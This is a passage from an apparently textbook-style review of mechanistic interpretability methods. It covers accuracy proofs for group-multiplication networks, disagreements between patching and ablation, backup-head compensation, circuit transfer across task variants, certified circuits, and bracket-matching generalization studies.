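Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of a network's accuracy:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the account exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, work out how far the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. Work out the largest amount by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
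4. If the lead is larger, the real network must be right on that pair. The share of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

A good account should give a high guarantee in less time than running the network on every pair. On 100 networks for permutations of five items, the results were:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
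| Vectors shared between neurons | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | Not reported |

The 50.4% is an average over two very different groups. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0 for about half of all the networks. The method always assumes the worst about anything an account leaves open, so the zero for cosets alone does not show that the coset account is false. For example, the account does not specify which numbers the neurons should use, and a bad choice would ruin the network's accuracy.

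Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for one account over its rivals, although failing them would have been strong evidence against it. The interventions changed signs and activation functions across the whole network. An interchange test for each proposed variable would be more specific, but it still could not distinguish between accounts that make the same predictions.

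A later theoretical paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves that training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), where its weights take the simple "rank-one" form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their input and that the network trains on the complete multiplication table. Since this leaves no unseen inputs, the theorem explains why the features appear but is not evidence about generalization. The main theorem also does not establish that the vectors form a small set that the matrices rearrange, the property that produces the cosets.

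In the study by Wu and colleagues, 45 of the 100 networks depart from the proposed circuit and still lack a full explanation, although they multiply permutations almost perfectly and have both of the properties that the earlier papers described. In some, the numbers for the items vary from neuron to neuron, and these networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the 25 combinations are missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, which would make the proposed circuit real but incomplete. The networks could also be running another compact algorithm, or none.

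Proof length gives a fairly precise meaning to the last possibility, that a network has no compact algorithm. If it has none, no proof of its accuracy could be much shorter than checking every pair. The time to check every pair grows with the cube of the number of permutations, but only with the square for the proof from shared vectors. Failing to find a short proof does not show that none exists, so the best evidence for this possibility is a direct description of the many rules the network uses instead.

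## When swapping a component matters and removing it does not

The disagreements so far were mostly between swaps and accuracy on new inputs. A swap can also disagree with an ablation of the same component on the same input. One common cause is redundancy, which an example with only three components can show.

### Three components that share one job

Suppose three components each output a number, and the network adds the numbers and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On input P each component outputs +1, and on input Q each outputs −3. A researcher now replaces the output of one component and leaves the other two alone:

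| Replacement for one component's output | Sum and answer on P | Sum and answer on Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, "yes" | −9, "no" |
| Its value on the other input | −1, "no" | −5, "no" |
| Zero | 2, "yes" | −6, "no" |
| Its mean over P and Q, which is −1 | 1, "yes" | −7, "no" |

Only the swap from Q into P flips the answer. The reverse swap does not, because a single +1 cannot outweigh two values of −3. Resample ablation over P and Q gives the wrong answer on P half the time, so it reveals an effect that zero and mean ablation both miss.

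Both results are accurate. The component carries the information that distinguishes P from Q, and on P it can outweigh the other two. But the network doesn't need it, because the other two give the right answer without it. It would be a mistake to conclude from the flip that the network depends on this component, or from the ablations that it plays no part.

Averaging over both swap directions hides the asymmetry. If the high-level model has a single variable that determines the answer, and the alignment map assigns one of the three components to it, the prediction is right for three of the four base-source pairs, so the IIA is 75%, compared with 50% for a unit that does nothing.

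The swap flips the answer because −3 is large enough to outweigh the other components' outputs. Redundancy alone does not produce the disagreement. If each component output −1 on Q, the swap into P would leave a sum of 1, and the answer would stay "yes". The swap also creates a state that neither input produces, since the three components always agree on P and Q. That state activates no hidden pathway, because the network only adds, but the flip shows what the component can do rather than what it normally does alone.

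### The patching-ablation dissociation theorem

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* turns this kind of example into a theorem. Let $m(x)$ be the network's score on input $x$, where a positive score means one answer and a negative score the other. The idealised model writes the score as

$$m(x)=m_0(x)+\sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active component $i$ is on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is how far one unit of that activity moves the score, and $m_0(x)$ is the contribution of everything else. For a base $b$ and a source $s$, the two interventions change the score on $b$ by

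$$\text{swap: }\ \beta_i\big[\alpha_i(s)-\alpha_i(b)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{removal: }\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(b)$$

The answer flips when the change pushes the score past zero. Only the swap depends on $\alpha_i(s)$, so neither effect limits the size of the other. In the example, $\beta_i$ is 1 and the score on P is 3. The swap changes the score by −3 − 1 = −4, which takes it to −1 and flips the answer, while the removal changes it by only −1, which leaves it at 2.

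The paper also proves that such cases exist for any number of components, provided there are at least two. In its construction, each component contributes −½ to the score on the base and 1 on the source, and the rest of the network brings the base's total score to −1. Swapping any one component raises that score to ½ and flips the answer, while removing it raises the score only to −½, which leaves the answer unchanged.

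The proof needs three assumptions. The components' contributions must add up, removing one must leave all the others unchanged, and the answer must depend on the sign of a linear function of the total. Real transformers usually violate the second assumption, because later components read what earlier ones have written. The paper works out the resulting error for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. If a researcher removes only the head, the MLP's output changes by

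$$\Delta(x)=g\big(r(x)-\eta(x)\big)-g\big(r(x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the state that the MLP normally receives, $\eta$ is what the head added to it, and $g$ is the MLP together with the normalization step before it. The idealised model treats this change as zero. If the researcher removes only the MLP, there is no such error, provided that this layer feeds the output directly.

The experiments used small transformers that learn a lookup task. Each input lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and a token. With one marker, the token is the key to look up; with the other, it is a different key that the network must first translate with a fixed code. In one trained network, swapping the output of the first-layer MLP was enough to switch between the two formats, flipping the answer in 85% of 20 validation pairs. When the directions along which this output differs between formats were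 deleted, the network still got 57% of the inputs in the receiving format right. Almost all of its errors came from looking up the token without translating it, so the removal damaged the translation but not the lookup.

This disagreement is milder than in the three-component example, since the removal spoiled 43% of the answers. The paper also uses redundancy to explain why the swap moved the score slightly past the source's own score (a median of 1.043 times the full distance), but its construction does not support this. With $n$ equal components, each swap covers only $1/n$ of the distance, and in the three-component example it covers 4 of 12. A swap can overshoot only if the rest of the network pushes the score in the opposite direction.

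The paper compared the idealised model's predictions with the results of 39 removals of one or more components in five trained networks. The larger the error in the predicted score, the less often the model predicted the answer correctly (a rank correlation of −0.83). This is close to what one would expect anyway, because a small error in the score seldom changes its sign. A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 removals failed in nine of the 39. A smaller network trained on another task gave a similar correlation, −0.90 over 15 removals. The results from these networks show that the two tests can disagree after ordinary training, but not how often they do so in large language models.

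### Components that matter only when removed

The theorem also implies that removing a component can matter when swapping it does not. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components and answers "yes" when the sum is positive and "no" when it is negative. One component outputs +2 on every input, while the other outputs −1 when the right answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". The sums are 1 and −1, so the network is always right. Swapping the constant component's output between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero gives sums of −1 and −3, so the network always answers "no". The component is necessary but carries no information about the input. Mean and resample ablation would both leave the answers unchanged, because they replace its output with the same +2.

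Few components in a language model are constant, so the question becomes which intervention does more damage. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared swaps with zero ablation for every attention layer and MLP in GPT-2 Small and another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They intervened at the last position of the prompt and measured

$$\delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

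where $Y$ is the lead of the right answer over a chosen wrong one, and the subscripts mark its value after each intervention. A positive $\delta$ means that content from another prompt disturbs the network more than no content at all. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the component carries task content. They interpret a negative $\delta$ as a sign that the computation merely needs the component to be there. Because the changes are squared, the measure does not separate harm from improvement.

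The first MLP in GPT-2 Small shows both patterns. On factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", its $\delta$ was 0.103, and the swap term was 2.31 times the zero term. Inserting its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from the model's top prediction to its 95th. On indirect object identification, the same MLP's $\delta$ was negative, and attention layers 9 and 10 had the clearly positive values.

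A further experiment suggests why. When the source and base prompts were about the same relation (citizenship, for example), the swap term for this MLP on factual prompts fell from 0.214 to 0.081. When they shared a subject instead, it fell only to 0.172. So the MLP seems to carry mainly information about the kind of answer a prompt calls for. Prompts for indirect object identification all call for the same kind of answer and often end in the same word, "to", so a swap between them probably replaces the MLP's output with something very similar. If so, the MLP has the same function in both tasks, and the swap results differ only because the prompts in one task are more alike. A swap that has no effect therefore shows that the component carries nothing that distinguishes the inputs in the experiment, but it may still carry information they share.

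Negative values need extra caution because zeroing a component may itself do damage by putting it in an unnatural state. For the first MLP on factual prompts, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation and again got a positive difference of 0.067.

### Necessary for one task and for all the others

Removing a component may damage a task by breaking machinery that every task uses, so researchers should check whether it damages other tasks too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran this check on five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

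Patching every component takes one run per component, so the study used two faster methods that estimate the effects. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between a component's outputs on two paired inputs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the right answer's score is to that output. It averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal computed using different rules for passing importance back through the network. A task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. The study then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

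Removing any large set of components can hurt a model, so the necessity score includes a control:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control removed})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

The control is a random set from outside the circuit, meant to have the same number of components of each type. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares the damage from its own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

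$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\tfrac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after removing task $B$'s circuit. The study calculated both measures for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, and for circuits made of single MLP neurons. These are the averages, with the results for mean ablation in brackets:

| Method | Units | Necessity | Specificity gap |
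|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | 0.56 (0.59) | 0.7 (1.6) |
| RelP | Heads and MLPs | 0.11 (0.14) | 5.4 (6.9) |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 0.49 (0.49) | 29.4 (36.1) |
| RelP | Neurons | 0.50 (0.45) | 26.8 (30.7) |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs would pass an ordinary necessity test, but removing another task's circuit does nearly the same damage (the specificity gap is 0.7 points). The neuron circuits are about as necessary and far more specific, except in indirect object identification, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

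The composition of the circuits explains much of this. In both Llama models, the EAP-IG addition circuits include all 28 MLPs, so removing such a circuit switches off every MLP in the network, which would probably make the model fail at any task. This also undermines the necessity score, because no MLPs are left for the control to include. Part of the 0.56 may therefore come from comparing the loss of MLPs with the loss of attention heads.

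In the base Llama model, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components: 14 MLPs and three heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant words in every task. The study treats this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose. The addition circuit also has components of its own. Removing only those it does not share with another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

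For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, whether EAP-IG or RelP selected the components. The damage is therefore not just a side effect of choosing zero, and constant components like the +2 above cannot explain most of it, since mean ablation would preserve them. The shared components probably carry information that varies with the input and that many tasks need, such as which words the prompt contains. They may also carry a task variable, since EAP-IG selects components by the estimated effect of a patch, but the low specificity makes the damage from removing them poor evidence that they do.

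### Compensation by later components

In the three-component example, the remaining components keep behaving as before, but in a transformer they may change their behaviour after a removal. GPT-2 Small has three attention heads, known as name movers, that copy the right name to the output in indirect object identification. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

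To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact network. The lead fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. That is still two thirds of the original lead, so these eight heads explain only part of the model's resilience. Even so, the name movers' small ablation effect does not show that the intact model makes little use of them, because the effect is measured after the network has partly compensated for the loss.

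Swaps do not avoid this problem entirely. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component also includes interactions, meaning how much the component's effect depends on the state of the others. In the same GPT-2 circuit, these interactions make some components look unimportant and others look more important than they are.

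### Experiments that separate the cases

Swapping a component once and removing it once is not enough to distinguish redundancy from compensation, and a large removal effect may reflect either a task-specific role or a general one. The table lists the results to expect in clear cases, but real components can combine several of these patterns.

| Experiment | Redundant components | Compensation | General machinery |
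|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the component in both directions | May flip the answer in one direction only | Depends on how the others react | Little effect between similar prompts |
| Remove it alone | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Remove it together with its suspected partners | Large effect | Large effect | Little new information |
| Remove it and hold the suspected backups at their normal outputs | Little effect | Large effect | Damage may shrink |
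| Remove it and test unrelated tasks | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |

The effect of removing several components together depends on the replacement value, as it does when removing one. In the three-component example, setting two components to zero leaves a sum of 1 on P, so the answer is still "yes". Setting them to their mean instead leaves a sum of −1, which changes the answer to "no". With zeros, the answer changes only when all three components are removed, because the sum is then 0, which is not positive.

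Testing every combination of components is infeasible when there are many, so Gong and colleagues start with a set they already suspect, remove it, and measure how much the effect of removing each other component grows. This takes only two runs per candidate (one with the suspected set present and one without it) plus two shared runs. The method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed and not just heads that matter in any damaged network. In eight other language models, the components it selected filled gaps in known circuits better than random ones, but they beat a stronger control in only five.

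A joint removal also needs a control set of the same size, because removing enough of a network will break any behavior. Removing more components can also change the kind of error. In one of the lookup networks above, removing a single head made the network translate keys that needed no translation, on 93% of the relevant inputs. Removing both that head and the MLP in the same layer had the opposite effect: the network used 98% of the keys that did need translation without translating them. A researcher who recorded only one of these removals would have misjudged what the head and the MLP do together.

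Holding other components at their normal outputs can mislead when those components also pass on the signal under study. Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP on factual prompts while holding the late attention layers and MLPs at the outputs they have without the swap. This undid 82% of the swap's effect because those layers were passing the effect on rather than compensating for it. To show compensation, a researcher also has to show that the supposed backups become more active after the removal, as the eight heads in GPT-2 did.

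The test on unrelated tasks can mislead if the tasks have something in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neuron circuits for the easy and hard science questions overlapped, unlike those for almost every other pair of tasks. If removing a component hurts performance on both sets of questions, the component may be specific to science questions or to multiple choice, so a researcher should also test the removal on ordinary text or a task with a different format before concluding that the component is general-purpose.

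## Circuits that hold on one set of inputs and fail on another

Removing a few components shows how well the rest of the network performs without them. A sufficiency test instead ablates everything outside the circuit. One set of prompts determines which components the search selects, and another determines the circuit's score. A circuit can therefore match the network on one kind of prompt and fail on another, even if the full network handles both well. The simplified bracket-matching networks had a similar weakness.

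### How a search finds and scores a circuit

Most searches treat the network as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. A method such as EAP-IG estimates how much each edge matters on each prompt. The researcher averages these estimates over the dataset, keeps the highest-ranking edges (the top 5%, for example) and ablates the others. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses the same faithfulness formula as Nikankin and colleagues, but measures performance by the average lead of the right answer over a wrong one. Ablated edges carry the values they have on a different prompt. The score of circuit $C$ on dataset $D$, written $f(C,D)$, is 1 if the circuit has the same average lead as the network, and can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

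Because the search averages over prompts, it returns one circuit even if the network handles some prompts differently from others. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name what one of the boxes contains.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
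|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, and 98% of its edges come from one or both of the separate circuits. You couldn't tell from its two high scores that it combines two mechanisms. The same kind of mixture could go unnoticed in a dataset for a single task.

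### Transfer between variants of one task

To look for such mixtures, Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: seven of indirect object identification, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence of names. Each variant changes the complexity, wording or subject matter but keeps the task the same. For example, a story may have three people instead of two, or call them "Person X" and "Person Y". In entity binding, the question may be about any of the first eight objects.

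They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 others, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared only variants that differ in one respect and skipped tasks that a model does badly, which left 136 pairs. When the circuit from variant $i$ runs on prompts of variant $j$, its shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

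The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the noise floors of both variants. To estimate a variant's floor, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points and the highest was 21.9.

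| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

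Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The change from names to letters is the most convincing case, because in all three models each circuit fails on the other's prompts. Llama answers every prompt of both kinds correctly, but its name circuit scores 0.78 on letters, compared with 0.92 for its letter circuit, and its letter circuit scores 0.79 on names, compared with 0.90 for its name circuit.

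Two of the other pairs are much weaker examples. Qwen's circuit for the eighth object scores 0.96 on questions about the third object, while the third object's own circuit scores 1.08. The rule counts this as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to the full network's score of 1. For the fourth and eighth objects, the shortfall in one direction is 5.9 points, only just above the floor of 5.3. Both pairs fail clearly in the other direction, so they look more like one-way transfers.

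### Different edges for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words are. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The words come from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture of all four. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, ablates edges one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

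A common measure of overlap between two circuits divides the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this overlap is 0.37 for circuits from different bands and only 0.39 for circuits from two searches within the same band, so most of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself. When tested on data from another draw of the same band, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their original accuracy.

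Bayat Makou and colleagues count different circuits as one mechanism if they can replace each other in use. Their main measure starts from a core of edges that all five conditions share. They add the edges specific to one band and compare the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band's own inputs}}$$

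In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band's own inputs and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

It is unclear which edges this test added. In all five models, the gain on the band's own inputs equals, to two decimal places, the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. But the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition do almost nothing to close this gap. The test may have added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share. If so, the efficiency shows that whole circuits transfer, but not that the band-specific edges are interchangeable.

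The second, more direct piece of evidence is that edges appearing in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70 million parameters, so circuits for different bands largely rely on the same edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the whole internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the same four models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. But these scores come from late layers (the last layer in two of the models), where the state probably already contains the answer. They show that the network stores the answer in the same form across bands, but are weaker evidence about whether it computes the answer in the same way.

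To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, and a cue at the start of the prompt selected which one to use. One rule copies a word from the prompt, and the other looks up a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the rules depend on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so the edges for one rule did not help with the other.

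### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies mostly measure different things. Word frequency doesn't change what the copying task requires, but adding a third person or an eighth box may require extra steps. The studies agree on the most similar tasks, literal copying and sequence completion. All nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transfer both ways. Rai and colleagues' results also support the warning against judging mechanisms by overlap. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way.

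The two studies also measure success differently. Rai and colleagues use how far the right answer leads, while Bayat Makou and colleagues use accuracy. A circuit that keeps 78% of the lead may still get every answer right, so the same result could count as a failure by the first measure and a perfect transfer by the second.

Averaging can also hide failures that testing each direction separately would reveal. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Some of these pairs might count as one-way transfers under Rai and colleagues' rule. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

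Transfer scores also depend on how strictly the researcher ablates. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, even edges that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their core, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. This looser test can make an incomplete circuit appear to work on almost any input.

### Circuits that are right where the network is wrong

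A circuit can also fail on the prompts in its own discovery dataset that the network gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the network, separately for the network's right and wrong answers. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small ranks the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would therefore agree with the network on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

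They tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and circuits from three automatic searches, including Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. These are the results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
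| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand has a faithfulness of 0.956, so the usual score does not reveal the problem. The three automatic searches were even set up to match the network's whole output, including its mistakes. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

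Circuits do not always reproduce right answers more often than errors. On a task about Python function documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers. On multiple-choice science questions, narrow margins between answers explain part of the gap. A Llama circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that the full network had chosen by margins similar to those of its errors. On indirect object identification, the gap remained after right answers and errors were matched by margin in the same way.

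Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position, chosen to reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many right answers. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the scores towards the wrong name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced 20%.

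Some of the missing parts carry information that should be irrelevant to the task. In a sentence where one person gives another a bone, the object shouldn't affect which name comes next. But when the added heads received information about a snack instead of a bone, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object seems to affect heads that normally steer the network away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues held those heads' outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

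The original circuit looks more like a general algorithm than the network does, because it leaves out some of the influences that make the network fail. Someone who used the circuit to predict the network's behaviour on new sentences would expect too few mistakes.

### Choosing components for stability

If a circuit contains accidental features of its dataset, one remedy is to keep only the components that a search selects again and again. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by running an existing search 1,000 times. Before each run, they delete every example with probability $p$. If more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select a component, it is certified "in", and if more than $\tau$ leave it out, it is certified "out". Otherwise the method abstains and omits the component. With 99.9% confidence, the guarantee covers up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements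 of examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because a run deletes all $r$ edited examples with probability $p^r$, and the edits then make no difference. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r\ge 1.5-\tau$. For images, Anani and colleagues usually set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95. These values satisfy the condition for one edit, since 0.6 is more than 0.55, but not for two, since 0.36 is less.

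The default guarantee covers a change to a single image. According to the theorem, a certified decision stays the same after such a change, but the reasoning only shows that the component stays in the circuit in most runs. A component just above the 95% threshold could fall below it, and the method would then abstain.

Nothing in the guarantee concerns new kinds of images, so Anani and colleagues tested those separately. They found circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and ran them on four other image sets. These are the accuracies for the network ResNet-101, with each circuit type at its best size for each set:

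| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that classifiers often get wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (anomalous images) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On the four shifted sets, the certified circuits were also 15% to 41% smaller than the ordinary ones. In a stricter test, Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the shifted images and compared them with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than ordinary ones did, except on ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes for both types.

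The accuracies do not show that the circuits explain the network. On ImageNet-A, the network is wrong 93% of the time, so a circuit that is right 94% of the time cannot be reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The results may mean that the network contains useful crocodile features that other components override. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show whether it can distinguish its own class from the rest.

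### What can cause a failed transfer

A noisy search is the easiest cause to check. Rai and colleagues' noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not of search prompts. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant overlap by only 0.58, little more than circuits from most pairs of different variants. A researcher can repeat the search on fresh prompts of the original kind and see whether every resulting circuit fails on the new kind. Keeping only the edges that most searches select also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues raised circuit accuracy by about five points this way.

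A failure that survives these checks may come from an incomplete circuit. In that case, the network uses the same mechanism on both kinds of input, but the original prompts did not need all of it, so the search left some parts out. One-way transfers fit this explanation well. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mainly from sums of three numbers also works for sums of two, but the reverse transfer fails. Restoring the missing components, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows which parts the new inputs need.

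The remaining possibility is that the network uses a different mechanism on the new inputs, and restoration cannot rule this out. The circuit for addition and entity binding worked on both tasks because it contained the parts for each. Removing each set of parts from the full network gives better evidence. In the small transformers with two rules, removing attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but left the memorized answers intact, while removing the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. In large language models, such a test also has to account for general-purpose components, because removing them damages unrelated tasks too.

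Rai and colleagues suggest a way to find candidates for this experiment without knowing which inputs differ. Their method groups prompts by the edges that matter for each prompt, then searches for a circuit in each group. For all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, it put most prompts of the two variants into separate groups. But the groups' circuits clearly separated the variants in only four of the seven cases, and random groups also produced some separation in two. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping, so it may miss mechanisms that differ only in part.

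## Structures that predict generalization although the network does not rely on them

Circuits that researchers confirm on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Researchers can also predict a network's behaviour on new inputs from internal features that tend to accompany one kind of generalization, whether or not those features cause it. Huang and colleagues predicted correct answers from variables they had already shown to influence the output. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, dropped that requirement. They trained 270 small transformers on a task with more than one possible rule and found that attention patterns on familiar inputs predict which rule a network follows on new ones. Some of these patterns accompany a rule even though removing them does not weaken it.

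The project began as a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, in which Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of bracket task to challenge the view that only causal interventions can explain a model's behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) released the weights of the 270 networks with a companion paper, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*.

### One training set, two rules

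Each network takes a string of up to 40 round brackets and outputs "true" or "false". As in the earlier bracket-matching task, depth means the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is true if its final depth is 0. Under the Nested rule, the depth must also never fall below 0, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket.

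| String | Depth after each bracket | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|(()) | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
|) | 1, 0, −1 | False | False | Yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can get all of them right with either rule. The out-of-distribution test uses 1,000 strings that satisfy only Equal-Count. Li and colleagues score it by the Nested rule, so a network that follows Nested gets 100% and one that follows Equal-Count gets 0%.

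The networks have one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Each was trained with one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Each combination of settings has 15 networks, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, the accuracy of two networks with the same settings could differ by more than 90 percentage points.

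When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers to the new strings, they saw three clusters:

- Equal-Count: 66 networks scored exactly 0%, and 61 of them had one layer.
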